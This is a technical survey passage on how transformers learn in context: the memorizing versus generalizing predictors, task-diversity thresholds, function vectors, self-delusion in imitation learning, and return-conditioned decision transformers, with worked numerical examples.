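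The match depends on the Gaussian prior. With other priors the posterior's mean and peak can differ, and gradient descent on the penalized loss moves toward the peak. The posterior also has a variance, here 1/6, so the Bayesian forecast for y at x = 3 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 9/6 + 1 = 2.5, whereas gradient descent on w gives only the mean. Most regression experiments train networks to output a single number, which hides this difference. A language model outputs a distribution, so the difference could be tested there.

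### Four estimates from two examples

Specific versions of the three accounts give different answers, even on two examples. Suppose a network has stored two tasks, w = 1 and w = 2.5, with equal prior probability. The task w = 1 misses the labels 2 and 4 by 1 and 2, so its likelihood is proportional to e^(−5/2) = 0.082. The task w = 2.5 misses them by 0.5 and 1, which gives e^(−1.25/2) = 0.535. The posterior probability of w = 2.5 is 0.535/0.617 = 0.867, and the posterior mean is 0.133 × 1 + 0.867 × 2.5 = 2.30. A network that retrieves the likelier task would use 2.5.

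The right-hand column shows what happens when both labels double:

| Procedure | Estimate of w, labels 2 and 4 | Estimate of w, labels 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero, step size 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Posterior mean, prior N(0, 1) | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Posterior mean, stored tasks 1 and 2.5 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Likelier stored task | 2.50 | 2.50 |

One prompt isn't enough to identify the procedure. A single gradient step with a step size of 1/6 would also give 1.67 on the original examples. If the prompt were (1, 2) twice, that step would give 0.67 and the ridge estimate from the Gaussian prior would be 1.33, because only the ridge formula adjusts to the size of the inputs. Doubling the labels would distinguish both procedures from those that use stored tasks, because both estimates would double, while no average of stored tasks can exceed 2.5.

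Telling whether a network averages the stored tasks or picks one is harder, because the two procedures agree once the evidence is strong. They differ most on ambiguous prompts. For example, when the labels change from 1.7 and 3.4 to 1.8 and 3.6, the average rises from 1.61 to 1.89, while the likelier task jumps from 1 to 2.5.

The estimates 1.67 and 2.30 both come from Bayes' rule and differ only because their priors differ. Wurgaft and colleagues call a Bayesian predictor "memorizing" if its prior covers only the tasks seen in training, and "generalizing" if its prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks were drawn. If a researcher drew the tasks 1 and 2.5 from N(0, 1) and trained a network on just those two, the memorizing predictor would give 2.30 and the generalizing predictor 1.67.

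### How many tasks it takes to generalize

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these predictors a transformer learns. They drew a fixed set of up to about a million hidden vectors from a Gaussian and trained eight-layer transformers on prompts that used only those vectors. Each prompt had up to 16 noisy examples, each with an eight-entry input. They then tested the transformers on the training vectors and on new ones.

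With up to about 64 training vectors, the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor, accurate on the training vectors and poor on new ones. With more vectors, they did much better than the memorizing predictor on new vectors. At 2¹⁵ vectors (about 33,000), they were as accurate as ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, while the memorizing predictor was still clearly worse.

The researchers also varied how many prompts per vector they trained the networks on. More prompts per vector made the networks less like ridge regression below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors, but more like it above the threshold. This happened even though the extra prompts used the same limited set of vectors and should have made those vectors easier to memorize. The threshold only about doubled each time the number of entries per input doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of vectors needed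 to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of entries.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks were memorizing imprecisely, with each stored vector blurred into a small cloud. They built a predictor that works this way and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new vectors, but the networks still outperformed it. Four times as much training did not move the threshold in a smaller network, which makes it less likely that the networks above the threshold just needed more time.

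Xie and colleagues' networks were trained on five concepts and failed on new ones, while Garg and colleagues' network was trained on 10,000 vectors and did not fail on new ones. The number of training tasks may explain the difference.

Raventós and colleagues called the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network there matches ridge regression instead of the memorizing predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. The network therefore isn't doing Bayesian inference with the training distribution as its prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior, so the question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian.

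This redescription can be tested, because the alternative prior is the distribution from which the researchers drew the vectors, which they fixed before training, and the networks could have matched neither predictor. Raventós and colleagues also repeated the experiment with vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The networks learned the best predictor for that distribution instead, so transformers don't just have a built-in preference for ridge regression. The redescription still doesn't explain why training on a finite set of tasks produces a prior that covers tasks outside that set.

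### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two predictors in three settings: their urns, noisy linear regression and a classification task. In the classification task, the prompt lists noisy items labeled 0 or 1 and ends with another noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor uses only the last item and looks up which training items it resembles. The generalizing predictor compares the last item with the others in the prompt and copies the labels of the closest matches.

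The number of training tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096. After a short initial period, the networks' forecasts were close to those of a memorizing predictor, a generalizing predictor or a mixture of the two. More tasks favored generalizing, and longer training favored memorizing. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks could handle new tasks early in training but later lost that ability, a pattern known as transient generalization.

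To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as hypotheses. The prior favors the simpler predictor, and the training data favor the one with the lower loss. After N training steps,

log odds of memorizing = c · N^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks, K_G and K_M are their complexities, and c, α and β are constants to fit. The exponent is 1 − α because networks learn less from each additional step than an ideal learner would. The network's forecast should then be the average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds.

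True complexity can't be computed, so the researchers wrote a program for each predictor and measured its size after compressing it with standard software. The memorizing program contains a table of every training task, so it grows with the number of tasks. The generalizing program is a short formula.

Suppose α is 0.5, the loss term is 0.1 × √N and the complexity term is 20. The generalizing predictor dominates until step 40,000, when 0.1 × √40,000 = 20, and then the memorizing predictor takes over. If more tasks doubled the complexity term to 40, the switch would come at step 160,000. Time to memorization therefore grows faster than the complexity term, and with enough tasks the model would not memorize in any realistic amount of training.

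The formula describes the networks' behavior very well. In regression it accounted for 97% of the variance in their outputs on average, and it was also accurate for combinations of task number and training time that the researchers had left out of the fit. But the researchers fitted the three constants separately for each of 72 combinations of setting, context length, task size and network width. In three of the classification cases, they also had to multiply the generalizing program's size by five, because the compressed code didn't reflect how hard copying is for a transformer compared with memorizing a few items. Compressed program size is therefore only a rough measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn. The formula also doesn't predict that networks trained at a constant learning rate tend to stop short of full memorization.

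### Whether generalization lasts

Raventós and colleagues concluded that networks above the threshold approach ridge regression for as long as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, the forecasts moved toward both predictors during training, but faster toward the memorizing one. They expect such networks to memorize eventually. However, these task numbers are far below any threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured, so the comparison is indirect.

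Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object that the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues describes the competition without deriving it from properties of the data. They work out for the urns how much data each predictor requires. The generalizing predictor only has to count and add one, so the amount of data needed to learn it depends on the number of colors and not on the number of urns. A memorizer has to estimate the proportions in every urn. Its loss exceeds that of a perfect memorizer by about

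(urns × (colors − 1)) / (2 × balls drawn in training)

With 512 urns and 32 colors, there are 15,872 proportions to estimate, and bringing the extra loss down to 0.005 nats takes about 1.6 million draws. Doubling the number of urns doubles the number of draws required. One-layer transformers closely followed these predictions, which have no fitted constants. According to this theory, generalization is always temporary if the network has enough capacity and the data never run out.

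Neither condition has to hold in practice. In the mathematical model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test loss rises during training with 10 training tasks but falls throughout with 100. A real network may also be unable to store all of its training tasks, however long it trains.

### Four phases and two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues studied this capacity limit in their two-layer transformers, using K random Markov chains with ten states each. They found four phases, which differ in whether the network memorizes or generalizes and in whether it uses the frequencies of single states or the transitions from one state to the next. Each phase has its own circuit:

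| Phase | Basis of the forecast | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from frequencies | How often each state has occurred | The first attention layer averages over the context, and a feedforward block turns the average into a forecast |
| Memorizing from frequencies | The stored chains that best fit those frequencies | The same average joins the current state, and the feedforward blocks look up stored transition probabilities |
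| Generalizing from transitions | What has followed the current state | An induction head |
| Memorizing from transitions | The stored chains that best fit the observed transitions | The first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states, the second attention layer averages the codes into a function vector, and the last feedforward block decodes it |

All networks began by generalizing from frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to memorize, at first from frequencies and then gradually from transitions. With more chains, they abruptly formed an induction head instead.

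Gibson and colleagues argue that this lower threshold results from a race between the induction circuit and the memorizing circuit. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, and whichever circuit gets ahead reduces the training signal for the other. Two interventions support this. Slowing learning in the induction circuit about doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. Among 64 networks trained on exactly 94 chains and differing only in their random starting weights, some quickly formed an induction head and others never did.

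The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect capacity. Between 94 and 7,000 chains, the networks generalized for a while and then memorized. Close to the upper threshold, halving the distance to it made the generalizing period about four times as long. A simplified version of the memorizing circuit showed that this threshold depends mainly on the size of the function vector and on the feedforward block that decodes it. Removing one hidden layer from that block lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

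The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a different method gave about 5,000. The training loss above the threshold was still slowly falling when training ended, so these networks might also memorize eventually. Still, two thresholds would explain why some researchers have attributed the change from memorizing to generalizing to which of the two the network learns faster, and others to a lack of capacity. Raventós and colleagues found that larger versions of their small network had higher thresholds, as we would expect if capacity were the limit.

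### Function vectors that carry a posterior

The memorizing circuit fits both the retrieval and Bayesian accounts, because it retrieves tasks and weights them as Bayes' rule requires. Gibson and colleagues took the function vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted using the first chain's transition probabilities, which is retrieval in the sense of Hendel and colleagues' experiments on language models. Gibson and colleagues also fitted linear decoders to the function vectors and found that the vectors encode the posterior probabilities of the stored chains rather than a tally of transitions.

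Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe the geometry behind this. They trained small transformers on loaded dice, linear regression and Markov chains. Each training task k had its own vector θₖ in the middle layers, and the activation for a given context was approximately

average activation + Σₖ βₖ θₖ + a vector for the current token

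The weights βₖ add up to one and approximate the posterior probabilities of the tasks. If a network used this code for the two stored slopes above, the weights would be 0.133 and 0.867.

This code can't represent every new task. The mixtures of two stored dice all lie on a line, but describing an arbitrary six-sided die takes five numbers. Yan and colleagues proved that if the space spanned by the stored task vectors has too few dimensions, a network can't predict new tasks accurately while keeping its activations close to that space. In their trained networks, the information about new tasks was in directions nearly at right angles to that space, and these directions appeared only when the training tasks were diverse enough. The same network could use stored tasks on familiar sequences and context statistics on unfamiliar ones.

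Another experiment showed the scheme's limits. Its hidden task was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. No short summary of the context is enough to predict what comes next in such a sequence, and the task vectors lost the properties that Yan and colleagues had found in the other settings.

### When more layers help

Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper networks did better because extra layers allowed extra gradient steps. Raj and Reddy give another reason depth can help. They treat the forward pass as a series of measurements of the latent task. In each layer, attention pools a few numbers from the examples and adds them to a function vector. To compare depths fairly, they fixed how many numbers are pooled in total, so they compared eight layers pooling one number each with one layer pooling eight.

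With a Gaussian prior, depth brings no advantage because how much a measurement reduces uncertainty doesn't depend on its result. In the regression example, the posterior variance of 1/6 depends on the inputs but not on the labels. So a network does no better when its choice of each measurement depends on the previous result than when all the measurements are fixed in advance.

Raj and Reddy then constructed a prior for which waiting does help. Each task is a path through a binary tree with eight levels of branching, so there are 256 possible tasks. Every branching point has its own coordinate, and a task's hidden vector is nonzero only at the points on its path, where the sign shows which way to turn. A network that uses each sign to choose the next coordinate can follow the path with one measurement per level. If it has to choose its coordinates in advance, it needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 measurements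 to cover three levels. It can use fewer by measuring the sum of all coordinates at each level, since only one is nonzero, but the sum also adds up their noise. In one of Raj and Reddy's calculations, noise made the sums unreadable after about three levels and the step-by-step readings after five or six.

The trained networks largely behaved as the theory predicts. On Gaussian tasks, deep and shallow networks had about the same error. On tree tasks, the deep networks had lower error than the best one-layer strategy the researchers could compute, but higher error than the step-by-step strategy.

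Raj and Reddy also tested whether early results steer later layers. In these networks, the feedforward blocks use the function vector built up so far to set the attention keys, which determine what the next layer extracts from the examples. They recorded the keys for one task and inserted them while the network processed examples of another. The error rose sharply when the two tasks' paths split near the root and the swap began in an early layer. It changed little when the paths split late or the swap began in a late layer.

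Each of the three accounts describes something these networks do. The networks improve an estimate layer by layer, which makes them learned optimizers in the broad sense. They store the intermediate results in a function vector, and their output approximates a posterior mean. But they don't improve the estimate by gradient descent, so an estimate that improves with depth is not evidence for gradient descent in particular.

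The Gaussian result is also limited in scope because the theory assumes long prompts whose inputs vary equally in all directions, so one step size suits every prompt. When the spread of the inputs changes from prompt to prompt, a fixed step fails, as it did on the prompt that contained (1, 2) twice. Raj and Reddy cite work by Bordelon and colleagues showing that additional layers do help in that case.

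### What is still in dispute

Some apparent conflicts between the accounts, such as the one between "it runs ridge regression" and "it is Bayesian", disappear when we distinguish the function a model computes, the algorithm it uses to compute it, and the circuit that implements the algorithm.

The dispute about the prior has testable consequences, because the memorizing and generalizing predictors give different forecasts on the same prompt. In small networks, researchers can measure which predictor the network matches, and the answer depends on the number of tasks, the length of training and the size of the network. It is not known whether a network trained on enough tasks would keep generalizing indefinitely or would start memorizing if trained for longer than anyone has tried. It is also uncertain whether any prior fits language models, since several failed the martingale test.

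Researchers also disagree about the algorithm even when they agree on the function. To tell whether a network reaches the ridge estimate by gradient steps, Newton's method or a sequence of chosen measurements, they need evidence from intermediate layers, from prompts on which one of the methods would fail, or from interventions such as the key swaps. The same goes for circuits, since the averaging circuit in Gibson and colleagues' networks can also learn to generalize from transitions.

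Different accounts may be correct for different predictions by the same network. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on interleaved segments of several time series, with a label at the start of each segment showing which series was resuming. To predict the first value of a resumed segment, the network has to look up the label. From the second value on, it can infer the series from the latest value. The network learned to predict the second value well before it learned to predict the first, and the two predictions used separate circuits. Changing the labels left the later predictions largely unaffected. So the network used label-based recall to predict the first value and something close to Bayesian inference to predict the second.

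### From small networks to language models

The thresholds don't carry over. They range from 94 chains to more than 16,000 regression vectors and change with the architecture, problem size and training details. For text, nobody can write down the memorizing and generalizing predictors. As Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large text collection into tasks or how to count them.

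Findings about internal structure can be tested more directly. Yan and colleagues found that 12 pretrained language models concentrated information about the task in the prompt in a band of middle layers. When one instruction-tuned model was given the persona examples of Bigelow and colleagues, the weights on the task vectors shifted with the evidence much as a posterior would. Gibson and colleagues suggest that large models divide the work between layers much as their own networks do, but add that researchers have not yet found the circuit that forms function vectors in a large language model.

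Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all illustrated one factual relation, and corrupted prompts whose examples were inconsistent. Copying the activations from a consistent prompt into a corrupted one along only 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying them along all the remaining dimensions restored none. When the researchers inserted the activations for a different relation, the model's answers shifted toward that relation.

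Like the earlier function-vector experiments, this is good evidence that the model summarizes the task in a compact form, but it doesn't favor any of the three accounts. Tang and colleagues caution that they did not recover the full circuit.

Daniels and colleagues looked for their two-mechanism pattern in training checkpoints of OLMo, a language model, using a translation task with examples in the prompt. Like the small network, OLMo became able to continue a translation before it could start one, and its accuracy was clearly higher on the second token than on the first. But the first token of a translation may be harder for other reasons, and the separate circuits are known only from the small network.

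The results from small networks don't clearly predict how much language models generalize. In these experiments, networks generalized more when their training data was more diverse, but memorized more when they had more capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues found, for instance, that widening the feedforward blocks increased memorization. Language models have far more capacity and far more diverse training data than any network in these studies, so the two effects oppose each other, and nobody has measured which is larger for ordinary text.

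## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

In most of the experiments so far, someone other than the model wrote the context, but once a model acts, its context includes its own output. On the Bayesian account, every token counts as evidence about the latent task θ, whoever wrote it. In the earlier two-coin example, a model that writes "heads" itself when nobody has flipped a coin still raises its forecast for the next flip from 0.63 to 0.69.

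When a model writes a whole text alone, it is correct to update on its own earlier tokens. By the chain rule, sampling each token given all the earlier ones produces texts with the same probabilities as the training data, and it keeps a story consistent with its own beginning. This updating goes wrong when the rest of the sequence comes from the world, because what the model writes doesn't change the hidden task it faces. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term self-delusion for the error of treating an action the model generated as evidence about that task.

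### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Here θ is the location of the prize.

The model forecasts the expert's games accurately. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of one half of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

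Now the model takes the expert's place. It doesn't know θ, so it opens each box with probability one half. Suppose it picks box 1. The same calculation as before gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same after picking box 2. The true chance is one half, because the pick had nothing to do with where the prize was. A model that chose by these forecasts would turn down a sure payment of 90% of the prize's value in order to open a box. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give a version with a stock trader whose private information always leads to a profit. A model trained on the trades predicts a profit whether it buys or sells.

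Treating the pick as an intervention removes the error. After an action a and an observation o, the two posteriors are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if the task were θ. When the expert acted, that factor is real evidence. When the model acted without knowing θ, its action was equally likely whatever θ was, so the factor has to go. What the model observes still counts. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives 0/0, because no expert ever found a frog.

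Dropping the right factor requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of a box determined where the prize was, opening box 1 would put the prize there, and P(θ | do(a)) would equal P(θ | a). The records would look the same whether or not the choice determined the prize's location.

### A losing pull that raises confidence

The box example is extreme because the expert never errs. Ortega and colleagues also give a noisier example, a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. At the start, each arm has a probability of 0.2 of being the best.

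Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Expert pulls arm 3 | Arm 3 pays nothing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| Arm 1 is best (same for 2, 4 and 5) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.015 |

Conditioning uses the whole row, so after the disappointing result the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33. Intervening leaves out the column for the expert's pull, so after the same result the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08. Since the model imitates the expert, its chance of pulling arm 3 again is 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.27 under conditioning and 0.14 under intervening.

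The error then compounds, because a model that conditions on its own pulls counts each choice of arm 3 as 6-to-1 evidence that arm 3 is the best rather than any given other arm, and each loss as only 3-to-1 evidence against it. Every losing pull therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best. After five losses in a row, the model is 89% confident that it is.

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, one run settled on the best arm, and the other two spent 19 and 14 of their pulls on a single wrong arm. With intervening, all three runs tried more arms early on and were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. The intervening model in effect draws a task at random from its posterior and acts as the expert would in that task. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against reward.

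Six runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested the same kind of bandit over 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. A learner that conditioned on its own pulls matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first, random choice indefinitely and was right one time in five. A small change in either error rate could switch it from one outcome to the other. A learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Both learners computed their posteriors exactly, so imperfect training can't explain the difference.

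The change may be so abrupt because, while the model keeps pulling a wrong arm, its confidence in it drifts either up or down, depending on whether the choice or the feedback counts for more. If a payout identified the best arm 99% of the time, a loss would count 99 to 1 against an arm and would easily outweigh the 6 to 1 in its favor from having chosen it. Each choice also counts for less when the expert is less reliable, and Swamy and colleagues found that conditioning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes.

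Engineers have seen the same problem outside toy examples. Swamy and colleagues cite several reports of driving systems that were trained to imitate people and simply repeated their own last steering, braking or acceleration command. In their own experiments on simulated control tasks, learners trained on recordings did worse with access to the history than without it.

### When conditioning gives the right answer

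Conditioning and intervening agree whenever P(a | θ) makes no difference to the forecast.

Treating its own actions as evidence harms a model's forecasts only when there is a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the expert's actions and the outcomes. Suppose the expert in the bandit also has a favorite color, which affects the choice of arm but not the payouts. A model that conditions on its own pulls will form false beliefs about the color, but those beliefs won't make its payout forecasts worse.

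The two methods also agree when the observations reveal the task. If each box is labeled with its contents, θ is determined before the model acts, so the action adds no information about it. Partial information also reduces the difference between the methods. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be negligible where the observations are highly informative about the task and the expert's intentions, and large where they are ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

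Finally, the expert may have had no private information. If the recorded actions depended only on the history that the model also sees, then P(a | θ, history) is the same for every θ and cancels from the posterior over θ. A model trained on this expert's pulls would not treat a pull as evidence about θ.

### Training on the model's own actions

That last case suggests a remedy, because a model's own actions never depend on anything outside its history. Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme with two kinds of error signal. For observations they use factual teaching, in which the model predicts what the environment will do and pays a penalty based on what it actually does. For actions they use counterfactual teaching:

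1. The model predicts what the expert would do next.
2. It draws an action from that prediction, and this action goes into the history.
3. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done at this point.
4. The model pays a penalty based on the probability it gave to the expert's action, which then leaves the record.

A count shows why this teaches the interventional answer. Take 10,000 episodes of the bandit, with the first pull made either by the expert or by the untrained model:

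| Episodes | Expert pulls first | Model pulls first |
|---|---|---|
| First pull is arm 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| … and it pays nothing | 900 | 1,300 |
| … and arm 3 is nevertheless best | 300 | 100 |
| Share in which arm 3 is best | 33% | 8% |

Training on log-loss fits these frequencies. A network trained on the expert's episodes learns to treat a losing pull of arm 3 as evidence that the arm is good, while a network trained on its own pulls learns to treat it as evidence that the arm is bad. Both networks predict from the context without calculating an intervention. Conditioning on the model's actions does no harm in the second data set because those actions are independent of θ.

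In this scheme, the training gradient must not flow through the model's sampled action. Otherwise, the model could learn to choose actions that lead to situations where the expert is easy to predict.

A commenter on the post *language models can be utility maximising agents* argues that all of this is ordinary distribution shift, because the model learned in a setting where actions tracked θ and then had to act in one where they don't. On this view, anyone who knows that the link is broken can correct the forecast without causal concepts, by making the action independent of θ and changing nothing else. This gives the same result as a causal correction, so the disagreement is about whether knowing that the link is broken already counts as causal knowledge.

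Recorded demonstrations can't replace the corrections. Suppose the expert in a recording pulled arm 3, but the model in training picks arm 4. The recording doesn't show what arm 4 would have paid or what the expert would have done next. The trainer could switch to a recording that starts with arm 4, but the expert in that one probably pulled arm 4 because it was the best arm. Even a data set with every possible sequence has this problem, because θ influenced how often each sequence occurs. Someone who already knew the bandit's probabilities could still calculate the 8% by hand. How to build such assumptions about the hidden variable into the training of a general sequence model is an open problem, according to Ortega and colleagues.

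A model doesn't strictly need an expert's corrections, though, if it can act and get feedback on the results. Douglas and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on a padlock game with 15 switches. Ten of the switches have the same correct position in every game, and the other five change at random. The recorded experts knew the full code, so any switch they flipped ended up in the right position, and the model learned to predict that its own guesses would be right too. Douglas and colleagues then retrained it on its own games, relabeled as failures when the lock stayed shut. This brought the model's forecasts of whether the lock would open closer to the true probabilities. The KL divergence between the two, which they used to measure delusion, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which the model found the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

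### Asking for a high return

Another way to turn a predictor into an agent is to tell it that the outcome will be good and have it predict the actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on recorded games and control tasks. Each step in the context lists the return (the total reward from that point to the end), the state and the action, and the network learns to predict the action. To use the network, a person sets a high target return at the start. The network generates an action, a program lowers the target by the reward received, and the cycle repeats.

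This works surprisingly well on some tasks. A network trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when asked for the highest return. On nine data sets of simulated walking, running and hopping, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for a leading method based on temporal-difference learning.

With unlimited data, the procedure has a simple formula. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, apply Bayes' rule to the probability of an action a given a target return g. In a fixed state,

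P(a | g) = P(a) · P(g | a) / P(g)

So the network copies the recorded behavior, reweighted by how often each action led to exactly that return. The other returns an action led to don't affect its weight.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the effect of treating actions as evidence in a gambling game with three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The first gamble pays 1 half the time, but its losses are large enough to bring its average to −2.5. The second gamble never pays exactly 1. The training data came from a player who chose among the three at random. Of the games that paid 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the first gamble, so a model asked for a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time. It averages ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17, while the safe action would have guaranteed 1. A trained Decision Transformer did about as badly,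 scoring −0.02 at its best target return.

More data can't make conditioning on a high return reliable when the return depends partly on luck. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, training on all five million frames worked no better than training on 5% of them. Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does. When a return of 1 depends on winning a gamble, conditioning on it fails this test because it implies that the gamble paid off. Ortega and colleagues describe goal-conditioning as another form of self-delusion, since the agent picks the goal itself and then treats it as information about the hidden task.

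To fix this, Paster and colleagues group the recorded games so that knowing a game's group doesn't help predict the environment's random moves, then condition on the group's average return. With this change, the model chooses the guaranteed 1 in the gambling game. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that conditioning on the raw return comes close to the best policy if the environment is nearly deterministic and the target return is common enough in the data. Many standard benchmarks are close to deterministic, which helps explain the method's early success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists these requirements among the method's fundamental limitations.

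Conditioning on a return may sound like evidential decision theory, but EDT conditions in the other direction. It asks what return to expect given each action and takes the action with the highest value. Return-conditioning asks which action to expect given a return. One of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples separates the two, here with numbers filled in:

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of winning | Share of all games won this way |
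|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Each action accounts for half of all wins, so a model asked for a win picks A and B equally often and wins 50% of the time. An EDT agent compares the 90% chance of winning with A to the 10% chance with B, always picks A, and wins 90% of the time. In the gambling game, it values the safe action at 1 and the gamble at −2.5, so it correctly chooses the safe action. Neither example has a confounder, so CDT recommends the same actions, and the failures of the model asked for a win are not an objection to EDT. The post *language models can be utility maximising agents* describes building an EDT agent by having the model forecast the return for every available action and choosing the action with the highest forecast. It treats the Decision Transformer as a faster method that gives up some performance.

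Douglas and colleagues describe another error that switching to EDT doesn't fix. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. These players win only a quarter of the time after starting with diamonds, because most of them choose hearts later. A model trained on this data and asked for a win starts with hearts two thirds of the time. An EDT agent that relied on the model's forecasts would always start with hearts because, like the model, it would wrongly treat its later moves as random.

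Training the model on its own winning games helps here too. The first model starts with diamonds in a third of games, and in those games it goes on to play diamonds and always wins. With each round of retraining, that share rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that for win-or-lose games of limited length, this process converges on an optimal policy, provided the first model sometimes tries each action. Two rounds of retraining also improved a model that played tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. When it moved first and was asked to win, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half a win.

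### Language models and their own outputs

Nobody has shown that self-delusion explains much of what goes wrong in language models. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked later. They attribute such exchanges to the model treating its own sentences as evidence about the menu. Douglas and colleagues suggest that if a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, it may then defend the guess, because people who named an author in its training text usually knew who the author was. The commenter quoted above found this idea interesting but thought it needed more evidence.

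Markers in a chat model's context show who wrote each turn, so the model could learn to tell the two kinds of text apart, but it may not.

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude-1.2, an early Anthropic model, choose repeatedly between two slot machines in imaginary casinos. Each prompt listed the earlier results. They then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to its choices, in which the estimated value V of a machine moves toward each reward r:

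V ← V + α (r − V)

The best-fitting learning rate α was 0.86 when the result was better than expected and 0.08 when it was worse. If Claude-1.2 valued a machine at $0.25, winning $0.50 would raise this to about $0.47, while winning nothing would lower it only to $0.23. Seven other language models also updated asymmetrically. When the prompt included what the other machine would have paid, bad results counted for more than good ones for that machine. When the prompt stated that "someone else" had played, good and bad results counted equally.

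So Claude-1.2 reacted differently to the same kind of result depending on whose choice had produced it. This looks like self-delusion, because in the five-armed bandit, too, having chosen an arm offsets the evidence of a loss. But Schubert and colleagues found the same asymmetries in small transformers that they trained by reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Those networks learned from their own choices rather than from those of an expert with hidden knowledge, so self-delusion can't be the cause there. Schubert and colleagues suggest that asymmetric learning may earn more reward in these tasks. They also caution that they inferred the learning rates from choices, and that some other process could produce the same pattern. A habit of repeating earlier choices might be one.

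In a later experiment, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors in a model's earlier answers affect its later accuracy. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, and scored only whether the latest addition was right. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at that turn, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

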